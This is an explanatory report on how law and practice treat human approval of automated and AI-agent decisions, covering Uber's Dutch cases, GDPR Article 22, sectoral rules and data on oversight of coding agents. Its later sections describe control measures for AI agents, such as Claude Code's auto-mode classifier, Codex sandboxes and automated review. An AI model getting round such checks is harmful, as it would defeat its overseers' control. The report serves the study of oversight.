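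In 2021, the Amsterdam District Court accepted Uber's description of its fraud checks as proof of meaningful human intervention, according to the law firm De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*. Uber said that its software applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud, and that a risk team then investigated under internal protocols that required it to look at facts beyond the software's signal. It also said that two employees had to agree on any deactivation.

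The Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion for three of the four drivers. *Uber judgment*, by the law firm BDK Advokati, explains that Uber had not shown how its employees influenced the outcome, and that the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or let them give their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the case, places the risk team in Kraków and reports that there were no examples or figures for cases in which the team spoke to a driver after a warning and based its decision on the conversation. Fountain Court (2023), from the chambers of the drivers' barrister, quotes the court's finding that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act". The trade publication TaxiPoint adds that Uber had not made clear what qualifications the reviewers had.

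Neither side disputed that Uber had held a personal interview with the fourth driver before the deactivation. The court considered this enough to make actual human intervention plausible. Article 22 does not require an interview, but an interview is strong evidence that someone looked at the case. It can bring out facts that the software did not have, and the driver can confirm that it took place.

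The two Amsterdam courts differed mainly in how much proof they demanded. The lower court accepted a description of the procedure, whereas the appeal court wanted to know what the employees had done in these particular cases. Requiring a second employee to agree made no difference, because two people can both follow the software's signal. A workflow diagram that includes a manager's approval is the kind of evidence that failed on appeal.

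The other judgments show how small automated steps can add up to a significant effect. EU Law Analysis (2021), a legal blog, reports that in 2021 the lower court found no proven legal or similarly significant effect from Ola's earnings profiles, detection of irregularities or assignment of trips, but took a different view of its automated penalties and deductions. According to the AI Incident Database, the appeal court went further and ordered Ola to explain how it used earnings profiles and fraud probability scores in automated decisions.

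The same account describes the court's reasoning on Uber's dynamic pricing, which sets the fare for each ride. A single fare hardly matters to a driver, but the court considered the system as a whole and saw "successive decisions, each with financial consequences". An AI agent that assigns shifts or sales leads to staff works similarly. Someone who approves each assignment separately may see no reason to reject any of them, even though together they determine what a colleague earns.

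In October 2023 a court found that Uber had not complied with the April ruling and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus a further €4,000 for each day of delay (Eurofound, *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*, 2023).

### The fine of August 2026

On 17 August 2026, the Dutch data-protection authority imposed a far larger sanction on Uber, a fine of €824,990,000 over automated decisions about drivers between 2018 and 2022. The case began in France in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human-rights association, complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by the French regulator, CNIL. The case moved to the Netherlands because Uber has its European headquarters there.

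According to Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber's systems temporarily suspended drivers for suspected fraud, such as taking detours to inflate a fare. The regulator also found that the systems had sometimes permanently deactivated drivers with low customer ratings. Uber denies ever automating permanent deactivations. It says the suspensions were usually brief, its policies include human review, and the fine is disproportionate. It also says it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. Uber has said it will appeal, so the findings may not stand.

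If they do stand, the part about temporary suspensions will matter most to companies that use agents. A common design lets an agent freeze an account, hold a payment or block a user immediately, and a person reviews the case later. The company may see the freeze as provisional, but the driver cannot work until someone lifts it. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that drivers had lost their income "from one moment to the next". Even a careful review afterwards does not make the original suspension a human decision.

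Another Dutch case may further test the reach of Article 22. In a collective action, the foundation WIE International alleges that Uber breaches the article by setting drivers' pay and allocating rides without human intervention. These allegations appear in Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc* and are not court findings. Separate EU rules on platform work regulate how companies such as Uber may use automated decisions.

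### The British and Californian tests

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but on 5 February 2026 the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling.

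The Act does not list what makes involvement meaningful, but ministers can make regulations specifying cases that do or do not qualify. Until they do, a company has to rely on the Act's broad phrase and the regulator's guidance. Ranking candidates is profiling, so the Act's reference to profiling counts against someone who approves an agent's ranking. The more closely her decision follows the ranking, the harder it is to call her involvement meaningful.

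Whether human involvement is real matters less in the UK than in the EU, because the UK has dropped the general prohibition on solely automated decisions and kept strict limits mainly for those that use sensitive data. For other significant decisions, a company may let software decide alone if it has a lawful basis, informs people about the decision, and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. A British employer whose manager only rubber-stamps the shortlist therefore owes candidates these safeguards. An employer in the EU would also need to meet one of the exceptions to the prohibition, or the rejections would be unlawful.

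California defines human involvement in more detail. Its regulations under the California Consumer Privacy Act cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which means that a business uses the output to decide without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must do or have three things:

- know how to interpret and use the output to make the decision
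- review and analyse the output, together with any other information relevant to making or changing the decision
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis

The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026. Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions, including hiring, lending and housing, have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the rules on automated decisions. They must then notify people before using the technology, explain on request how it works and, with some exceptions, let people opt out. These rules don't apply if a human reviewer meets all three conditions, so Californian companies have a strong incentive to claim that their reviewers do.

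California's three conditions resemble the test in WP251. The Californian wording is more precise about knowledge, since a reviewer must be able to interpret the output in order to use it. It also requires analysis, so a manager who has full authority and every file but signs without reading does not qualify. The UK test could lead to the same result, but the Act leaves more for regulators and courts to decide. None of the three tests sets a minimum time for review or a minimum rate at which reviewers must disagree with the software.

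### The proposed change to Article 22

The July 2026 omnibus on AI, which postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties, did not change Article 22 of the GDPR. The European Commission proposed amending that article in a separate bill on data law, published in November 2025 as part of the same digital omnibus package.

The proposal would reword the article as a list of situations in which solely automated decisions are allowed. Its most important change is that such a decision could be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. Under the present guidelines, the company with 400 applications has to explain why a recruiter could not read them. The Commission's wording would let the company argue that automation was necessary even if a recruiter could have read them.

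The amendment would not define human involvement, so the case law on token reviews would remain relevant. But companies would have less reason to add a token reviewer if they could more easily justify having no reviewer. They would still have to offer human intervention afterwards to anyone who asked for it.

### What a record of final approval can prove

Under the GDPR's accountability principle, a controller must be able to demonstrate that it processes data lawfully, as the CJEU reiterated in SCHUFA. A company that relies on human involvement should therefore expect to have to prove it. The guidelines, the rulings and the tests in the UK and California differ in wording but cover the same matters: the reviewer's authority, competence, information and time, and evidence that the reviewer actually considered the case. Time is implicit, because a reviewer needs enough of it to assess all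 the relevant data.

An ordinary approval record contains a name, a time and the word "approved". It proves that someone using the named person's account accepted the result, and it can prove that this happened before the rejection letters went out. The timing matters because a person who acts only after a decision has taken effect cannot have been involved in making it.

The record is some evidence of the manager's authority. If the software held the letters until she signed and gave her a working option to reject or edit the list, she had the technical power to change the outcome. But her employer might not have tolerated her using it. Past cases in which she or her colleagues overruled the agent, and the company followed their decision, are better evidence of authority.

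The record contains nothing about the reviewer's competence. The company would need to show that the person named had training and experience, and that she knew what the scores meant. Uber's difficulty over its reviewers' qualifications suggests that a job title is not enough.

The record can show what information she had only if the system also saved what was on her screen and which files she opened. Even then, she may not have read the files she opened. But a log showing that she opened none of the 380 rejected applications would be strong evidence against the company.

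Similarly, time stamps can disprove a review more easily than they can prove one. If the manager signed 25 minutes after the agent delivered its results, she had less than four seconds for each of the 400 candidates. If she signed after two days, she may have spent that time reading the results or doing something else.

Actual consideration is the hardest to prove, and a bare approval is almost no evidence of it. A note giving her own reasons for a borderline candidate would help, particularly if it mentioned something the agent had not. A changed ranking, a question sent to an applicant or a record of a conversation like the one Uber had with the fourth driver would also help. A reason that the software fills in automatically would add little, since it would be the same whether or not she had looked.

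## What do sectoral rules ask of the person who approves?

The AI Act and data-protection law apply across many industries, but rules for a single sector are often more precise about what a reviewer must do, and they vary widely. In California, a clinician must decide whether a health insurer may refuse a treatment as medically unnecessary. In the EU, a trading firm may let an algorithm send thousands of orders that nobody has approved, as long as people set its limits beforehand and can stop it. Most of these rules are older than today's AI agents, but they cover work that companies have begun to give to agents.

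### A qualified person must make the decision

Health insurers check whether the care a doctor orders is medically necessary, a process called utilisation review. California's Senate Bill 1120 (SB 1120) lets them use AI in this process but not to decide to refuse care. The law took effect on 1 January 2025, according to Open Minds' *California Requires AI-Assisted Medical Necessity Decisions To Be Supervised*.

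The California Legislature's *California Senate Bill 1120* (2024) bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or other licensed health professional who is competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues may determine medical necessity, so a dermatologist would probably not qualify to deny spinal surgery. The clinician must review and consider the requesting provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history where applicable, and the patient's individual circumstances. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2024) describes the result as an individualised determination for each member of a health plan.

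The law also restricts the software, which may not, for example, base its output solely on data about a group of patients. According to a California Assembly analysis, the state's two health-insurance regulators can impose administrative penalties on insurers that break the rules on utilisation review.

Suppose an insurer has an agent collect a patient's records, compare them with the insurer's criteria and draft a refusal. A physician could satisfy SB 1120 by reviewing the case after the agent finishes, if the refusal has not gone out and she considers the patient's own history. If she reads only the agent's summary, she may miss the detail that makes the treatment necessary. The law does not address summaries, but the insurer would have difficulty showing that she had reviewed the history if she had read only a summary.

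The ban on delay creates another problem for end-of-task approval. An agent that flags a request as doubtful and puts it on hold for a week has arguably delayed care before any clinician has looked at the case. A physician who later approves the request cannot undo that delay.

A dispute over Cigna, a large US health insurer, concerns how much a doctor's sign-off counts when the doctor barely looks at the claim. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong described a Cigna system called PxDx in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), a joint investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum. The system checked the test or procedure on a claim against a list of diagnoses for which Cigna accepted it. If the patient's diagnosis was not on the list, a company doctor signed off on the denial, often in a batch.

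ProPublica reported that over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete, and said it built the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings.

Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in 2023. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), they allege that its doctors used PxDx to deny thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review". Cigna contests the case and denies in *Cigna's Answer to Plaintiffs' Third Amended Complaint* (2025) that PxDx is an "algorithm".

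The court has not decided who is right, only whether the alleged facts, if true, would support a claim. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that in March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd dismissed the claims for denied benefits because none of the six plaintiffs had alleged enough facts to support them. He let some plaintiffs continue with claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty, the duty to act in the interests of a plan's members. According to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025), he did so because Cigna's own terms required a human doctor to evaluate the need for care.

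Two named plaintiffs remain after a third left the case on 12 August 2026 under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed twelve days later, shows that Cigna has produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The plaintiffs propose to ask the court on 29 October 2026 to let them represent other patients. The trial date is 30 November 2027. A similar class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

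SB 1120 took effect after the patients had sued, so the case does not test it. But if the reported average of 1.2 seconds is accurate, such reviews could not meet the law, because nobody can consider a medical history in that time. SB 1120 sets no minimum time, so a regulator would find it harder to judge whether a doctor who spent 90 seconds on each claim had complied. The California ruling suggests that an insurer's promise of a human decision can have legal consequences even where no AI law applies.

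### A professional answers for the work as their own

Lawyers may delegate more to software than insurers can, but they remain responsible for what they file and advise. In Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the American Bar Association (ABA), a national association of US lawyers, explained how its model rules of conduct apply to generative AI. The opinion is not binding, because the states set and enforce their own rules, most of which follow the ABA's model.

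Under the opinion, how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who wants to use AI to summarise a large set of long contracts can first test the tool on a smaller set, reading those contracts herself. If the summaries are accurate, she does not necessarily have to read every contract in the full set. The ABA thus allows a lawyer to rely partly on an earlier test instead of checking each output. The test is only useful if the later contracts resemble the earlier ones and the provider has not changed the tool since.

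The opinion is stricter about court filings. Lawyers must review the AI's output, including its legal analysis and citations, and correct any errors before filing. Leaving out a controlling authority, such as a binding precedent, counts as an error.

Suppose an agent reads 200 judgments and drafts a brief that cites 15. The lawyer can open all 15 to check that they exist and support the argument, so an approval at the end of the task works fairly well for these errors. But she will not discover that the agent overlooked a judgment that goes against her client unless she already knows the law or does some research of her own.

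A lawyer who first considers confidentiality when the agent delivers its brief may already have breached the duty to protect the client's information. Some AI tools learn from what users enter and might later disclose it to others. The opinion requires a lawyer to get the client's informed consent before entering confidential information into such a tool, and a standard clause in the engagement letter is not enough.

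Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing in a federal civil case certifies that, to the best of their knowledge after a reasonable inquiry, its legal claims are supported by existing law or a serious argument for changing it. This applies whether a junior colleague, a search engine or an AI agent produced the text.

*Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025), a Wyoming case, shows how courts apply the rule to people who sign without checking. A family was suing over a fire that they blamed on a hoverboard. Their lawyers filed a request about which evidence the jury could hear, and eight of the nine cases it cited did not exist. One of the lawyers, Rudwin Ayala, had used his firm's in-house AI tool to add case law to a draft without verifying the results.

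The judge fined Ayala $3,000, removed him from the case, and fined two colleagues $1,000 each. The colleagues had not written the text or used the tool, but they had signed the filing, and none of the three lawyers had checked the citations. The judge took into account that the lawyers had admitted the error, withdrawn the filing and paid the other side's related costs.

Other judges have imposed harsher sanctions. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama concluded that fines were not deterring lawyers from filing citations invented by AI. She publicly reprimanded three lawyers and disqualified them from the case, although only one of them had used ChatGPT to add the citations.

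In these cases the lawyers broke the rule because nobody did a basic check before filing. A lawyer who approves an agent's work after looking up every authority and considering what might be missing could meet her duties to the court. Under SB 1120, an insurer's clinician can also approve an agent's work after such a review, but must personally decide the matter. The lawyer's duty covers the whole document, including parts that involve no decision.

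### The user must be able to check the basis of a recommendation

US law on medical software concerns what the product enables its user to check. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software that supports a diagnosis or treatment can count as one. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, such software is not a device if it meets all four of these criteria:

- It is not meant to analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
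- It is meant to display, analyse or print medical information.
- It supports a health professional's decisions, or gives that person recommendations, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
- It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these criteria. This version, dated 29 January 2026, replaced one that was three weeks old. The guidance is not binding, so a developer may satisfy the law in another way. Software that fails a criterion is still legal, but the FDA can regulate it as a device and may require the developer to obtain clearance before selling it.

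To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how the software reaches its recommendations, which data it relies on and how well it performed in studies. The professional can then judge whether the studies covered patients like theirs. The software should also show relevant facts about the individual patient and point out missing or unexpected data.

One of the FDA's examples is software that uses practice guidelines to suggest treatments for kidney failure. It shows how the patient's data match the guidelines' criteria and whether any expected information was missing from the medical record. A doctor who sees that a recent blood test is missing can look for it before choosing a treatment. A recommendation with only a confidence score would not show her that the test was missing.

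The FDA also warns against overloading the user. It recommends putting the information most relevant to the decision first and making further detail available as needed. In some cases, the developer may have to test the product with users to find out whether they can review the basis of its advice.

A professional also needs time. In the FDA's view, software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not meet the fourth criterion because the professional is unlikely to have enough time to check its reasoning. The FDA adds that automation bias increases in urgent situations. This bias can lead people to follow wrong advice or to overlook a problem because the software did not flag it. Such oversights matter for final approval because a reviewer may correct everything on the screen without checking whether anything is missing.

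Under the guidance, the FDA would generally not focus its oversight on a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease from blood pressure, smoking history and other data, but it would focus on a similar program that predicts a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours. The National Law Review notes that "time-critical" could describe many situations in healthcare, so developers are still somewhat uncertain which products the FDA will treat as devices.

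A clinic's agent might read a patient's record, suggest three drugs and show which guideline supports each. If a doctor has time to check the sources before prescribing, the agent could meet the third and fourth criteria. If it also sent the prescription to the pharmacy, it would go beyond supporting a professional's decision. An agent that analyses an X-ray fails the first criterion, so it is a device however clearly it explains its results.

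These criteria concern how the developer intends the software to work. They do not require a doctor to open the sources, and the software does not automatically become a device if she accepts every suggestion unread. The FDA's approach can ensure that a reviewer has the means to judge independently, but whether she does so is a matter for other rules, such as those on malpractice.

### People set limits, watch and can stop the system

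Financial trading algorithms often act too fast for anyone to approve each action. The EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589 allows for this. It applies to investment firms that use algorithmic trading, in which a computer decides details such as the timing, price or quantity of an order with little or no human intervention. It would also apply to a firm that used an AI agent for this.

People give most approvals before the algorithm starts trading. Once the firm has tested the algorithm or a substantial update to it, a person designated by senior management must authorise its deployment. The firm must also limit what the algorithm may do when it first goes live, for instance by capping the number and value of its orders.

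Once trading begins, automatic controls check every order before it reaches the market. They block or cancel orders outside set price ranges and prevent orders of unusually large value or volume. The firm must also limit how many times an algorithm can repeat a strategy. When an algorithm reaches that limit, the system switches it off, even if nobody is watching, and it stays off until a designated member of staff turns it on again.

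Staff can let a blocked order through only temporarily, for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances. The risk-management function must verify the order and a designated person must authorise it. People therefore approve individual orders, but only the few that exceed a limit.

Article 16 requires people to monitor the algorithms in real time for as long as the firm is sending orders. The trader in charge of the algorithm must do this, and so must the risk-management function or an independent risk-control function. Whichever function does the monitoring must not be subordinate to the trader and must be able to challenge the trader's actions. Alerts must appear within five seconds of the event. If trading becomes disorderly, the firm must act as soon as possible.

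The firm must also be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, which the regulation calls "kill functionality". This cannot reverse completed trades. If an algorithm has bought €5 million of shares in error and has orders for another €20 million waiting, the kill function can stop only the waiting orders. The limits set beforehand determine how much damage the algorithm can do before someone reacts.

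The regulation requires people to authorise the algorithm before it runs and to monitor it while it trades. Checks after trading are also compulsory, but they supplement the earlier controls. A manager who only approved the day's trades at 6 p.m. would therefore not comply, even if she read every line.

Singapore is applying a similar approach to AI agents in finance. On 3 July 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published the white paper *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR) with banks and technology firms. According to Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents*, the white paper assumes that agents act at a speed "beyond practical human intervention". Institutions therefore have to define an agent's mandate and risk limits in advance and enforce them while it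 works.

Fintech News Singapore reports that SAFR concerns agents that can act on their own, for example by making payments, submitting trading orders or approving credit applications. Before each action, the framework determines whether the agent has authority to take it and whether a person needs to review it, and records the decision. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026) describes one use in which agents carry out routine payments and treasury transactions within a predefined mandate. A bank might, for instance, let an agent pay known suppliers up to a certain amount but have a member of staff review payments to new recipients.

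Banks don't have to follow SAFR. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) points out that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect. MAS's expectations are in its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management, issued on 7 October 2026. These apply to all financial institutions and cover AI agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*.

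The Guidelines make boards and senior managers responsible for overseeing AI risks. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* reports that institutions should apply controls in proportion to the risk, including human oversight, testing, monitoring and cybersecurity. Institutions should consider how much autonomy they give the system when they assess that risk, according to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*. AI for credit decisions or insurance underwriting needs stricter controls than AI that proofreads emails. A bank also remains accountable for an agent it buys from a vendor.

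The expectations on governance and risk assessment apply from 7 October 2027, and those on controls over the AI life cycle a year later. MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance it needs for agents, so the rules on when a bank's agent must wait for a person's approval may become more specific.

Regulators elsewhere have also questioned how much a human approver adds. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, put more weight on a firm's overall accountability than on human approval.

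Cost is another reason to limit approvals. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan of MongoDB, a database company that sells technology to businesses, cites McKinsey's finding that human oversight made up 70 to 75 per cent of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service agent. The AI model's usage fees made up 20 to 25 per cent. Pan argues that banks should reserve human judgement for cases such as rejected loans or large transfers to new recipients. The figures give banks a reason to want fewer approvals, but they don't show which approvals banks can safely drop.

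### A person must review a decision on request

The EU's Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) protects people who work through digital platforms, such as couriers and drivers. Member States must write it into national law by 2 December 2026. It imposes two separate duties. A person must make certain decisions, and the platform must review a wider range of decisions if a worker asks.

Article 10 requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account or contract, and any other decision equally harmful to the worker. This includes temporary measures. A platform therefore could not let an agent suspend a driver over suspected fraud and have an employee review the case the next morning.

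The agent could still gather the evidence and recommend a suspension, leaving the account open until an employee decides. The directive does not define how much thought the employee must give the decision for it to count as their own. But a platform that could show only that an employee clicked to approve would face the same difficulty as Uber in Amsterdam, where the appeal court wanted evidence of what the staff had done.

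The directive is more specific about the position of the people who oversee automated systems. The platform must provide enough of them, with the competence, training and authority to do the work, including the authority to override automated decisions. It also protects them from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing this job. This protection would cover an employee who overrides an agent's recommendations more often than her manager wants.

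Platforms must also evaluate, at least every two years and with the involvement of workers' representatives, how individual decisions made or supported by their automated systems affect workers. If the evaluation shows a high risk of discrimination at work or that decisions have infringed someone's rights, the platform must take the necessary steps, which may include changing the system or no longer using it. An employee who approves one case at a time could not do this evaluation, because discrimination may become visible only across hundreds of cases.

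Article 11 gives workers a right to an explanation of any decision that an automated system made or supported. The platform must give them a contact person to discuss the facts and reasons with. For the most serious decisions, such as suspending an account or refusing to pay for work, it must also provide written reasons by the day the decision takes effect.

The worker can then ask for a review. The platform must give a precise, reasoned reply in writing within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, offer adequate compensation. It must also take steps to avoid similar decisions, which may mean changing the system.

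Unlike the GDPR's right to human intervention, the Platform Work Directive's right to a review also covers decisions that software only supported, so a platform cannot avoid it by having an employee approve the agent's work. If a courier disputes a pay deduction that a manager has already approved, the platform must still review it and explain the result.

A review on request only helps people who know about a decision and are willing to challenge it. The ProPublica report cites a Cigna document estimating that 5 per cent of people would appeal a PxDx denial. If similarly few couriers complained, most mistaken deductions would stand. The written reasons may help, since a courier who learns that the agent recorded the wrong delivery time has a specific error to dispute.

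### The sectoral rules compared

The last column assumes that the organisation has no human check other than final approval.

| Rule | Who must act | When | On what information | Could final approval alone meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | A licensed clinician competent in the specific issue | Before the insurer denies, delays or modifies care | The provider's recommendation, the patient's history and individual circumstances | Yes, if the clinician considers each patient's case and the agent has not already delayed care |
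| ABA Formal Opinion 512 and Rule 11 | The lawyer who uses the tool or signs the filing | Before entering confidential data into some tools, and before filing | Enough to verify the output; for court filings, the authorities cited and any that are missing | For the accuracy of a filing, yes; for confidentiality, no |
| FDA guidance on decision support | The developer, who must enable a health professional to check the advice | Before the clinical decision, with enough time for a check | The method, data and studies behind the advice, and relevant facts about the patient | Only if the product lets the professional check the basis and meets the other three criteria |
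| EU Delegated Regulation 2017/589 | A designated person, the trader and independent risk staff | Before deployment and throughout trading | Test results, order limits and live alerts | No |
| MAS Guidelines on AI risk management | The board, senior managers and staff who operate the controls | Throughout the system's life, with expectations applying from October 2027 and October 2028 | An inventory of AI uses, risk assessments and monitoring results | No, though it can be one of the controls |
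| SAFR (voluntary) | The institution that sets the mandate, and a reviewer for escalated actions | Before the agent starts and before an escalated action runs | The agent's mandate and the proposed action | No |
| Platform Work Directive, Article 10: account and contract decisions | A human being with the power to decide | Before the restriction, suspension or termination takes effect | Not specified | Probably, if the person really decides; the separate duty to evaluate the system remains |
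| Platform Work Directive, Article 11: review on request | The platform, including a contact person for the worker | After the decision, with a written reply within two weeks of the request | The facts, circumstances and reasons behind the decision | No |

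## Where do people stand in agent deployments today?

Most data on how people oversee agents come from software development, which the AI Act rarely classes as high-risk. During 2026, the makers of coding agents began replacing requests for human permission with automated checks. Some engineering teams now don't see an agent's work until it is finished.

### How much freedom users give agents

Anthropic's February 2026 study used two sources of data. The first was Claude Code, its coding agent, which records whole sessions, so Anthropic could see when users approved actions or interrupted the agent. The second was the public API, the interface other companies use to build their own agents on Claude. These agents do many kinds of work, but Anthropic could see only their individual tool calls. It had Claude classify a random sample of almost one million of these calls.

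At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent among users with about 750 sessions. Some of this difference may arise because people who dislike working this way stop before they reach 750 sessions.

Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn is the work the agent does between a user's message and its next stop. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed. That is plausible, but experienced users may also take on harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. In 17 per cent of interruptions, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, which has little to do with risk.

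More than nine in ten turns by experienced users still ran without interruption, and the data do not record whether anyone was watching. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which a user could easily watch. The longest 0.1 per cent of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, and few people would follow an agent's log for that long.

On the public API, people were less involved in complex tasks. Some form of human involvement appeared in 87 per cent of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67 per cent on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. This may be because approving every step of a long task is difficult, and because experienced users, who grant more autonomy, take on more of the complex tasks.

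Anthropic's overall estimate of human involvement was 73 per cent. The company treats its estimates as upper bounds because manual checks showed that Claude sometimes found involvement where there was none. However, Anthropic cannot see what happens after a tool call, so an agent may appear to work alone in the data even if a manager reviews its finished report in another program.

Claude judged only 0.8 per cent of tool calls to be irreversible. This average is weak evidence about any particular agent, because agents that make many calls, such as those that edit files repeatedly, count for more in the sample. If the hiring agent from the earlier example sends its rejection letters itself, about a third of its tool calls are irreversible.

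Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined who makes the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. On average, users made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, and 20 per cent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Each prompt set off around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100.

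The agent took about 12 actions per prompt for users whom Claude rated as experts in the task, and five for novices. So the people best able to judge the agent's work let it do more before they looked. The study excluded non-interactive sessions, a substantial share of use, in which people presumably decide even less.

### Automated checks replace requests for permission

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that auto mode would be the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August. Users and administrators who had already chosen another setting could keep it. In auto mode, an automated classifier checks each tool call and blocks actions it flags as irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After a block, Claude looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session,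 the software returns to manual approval.

On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. The change therefore also affects people who use Claude for work other than programming. Auto mode remained optional for large companies on the Enterprise plan and for customers who use Claude through cloud services.

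Anthropic defends the change by citing tests in which the classifier stopped more dangerous commands than people did. It also argues that many users had already stopped approving actions one by one. In June 2026, 25 per cent of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission requests. About 62 per cent of users had used this mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer.

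Among active users of the command-line version, 49.5 per cent had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without approval. Anthropic reports that 5 per cent allow any command and another 43 per cent allow any code written in a language such as Python, which has almost the same effect. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with a rule, so either about half or about a quarter of active users had given the agent almost unlimited permission to run commands.

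Auto mode adds a check for users who had bypassed all requests, and it ignores the broadest rules while it is on. For users who had read each request carefully, it replaces a human decision with an automated one. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that run a live service.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, asks for approval mainly before going beyond set limits. A sandbox limits what Codex can technically do, and a separate approval policy determines when it must ask. For example, the sandbox may let Codex write files in one folder but not use the internet. Under the "on-request" policy, Codex works freely inside the sandbox and asks before going beyond it. A stricter policy requires approval for any command outside a trusted set, while under a third policy Codex never asks.

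By default, these approval requests go to the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes an option in which a second agent answers them instead, with no change to the sandbox or its limits. OpenAI reports that sessions with this option stop for human approval about 200 times less often than sessions with manual approval.

OpenAI's security staff also look at some of Codex's work afterwards. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, security software raises an alert when Codex does something unusual. An AI agent then reads the logs, including the original request and any approvals, and gives its analysis to the security team. The team can work out what happened in these cases, but it relies on automated systems to flag them.

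### Teams that receive finished code

Coding agents often deliver their work as a pull request, a set of proposed changes to the main code. A reviewer gives final approval before the changes are merged.

Adobe uses an agent to build and check pricing and promotional pages for more than 90 countries. Anthropic reports that the agent runs in auto mode and that engineers receive finished pull requests for review.

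*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a similar arrangement at Nuro, a company that develops self-driving technology. One of its engineers, Kai Zhou, started an agent at 10 p.m., and it worked until 5 a.m. and left him three pull requests. Nuro uses these overnight runs for tasks with a measurable goal, such as improving a score in its driving tests, so the agent can measure whether a change helped. During the day, Zhou usually has three or four sessions running at once and checks on them when he needs to.

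The same engineers still approve certain actions individually. Zhou reads each review Claude writes of a colleague's code before it goes out. Evan Magnussen, an engineering manager at the health-technology company Garner Health, has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. At the payroll company Gusto, Chad Kunsman checks every tool call by hand when an agent works on production infrastructure. He weighs the time saved against how catastrophic a mistake could be.

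All three still require approval for each action that affects other people or live systems. Anthropic published these accounts to promote auto mode, so they show that such arrangements exist, but not how common or successful they are.

### What 17 developers do

Dhanorkar and colleagues, all at Microsoft, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 and gave a less promotional account of how developers divide their attention. They found four forms of oversight, which roughly match points of intervention described earlier: setting limits beforehand (*a priori control*), working out the approach with the agent (*co-planning*), *real-time monitoring*, and *post hoc review* of the result.

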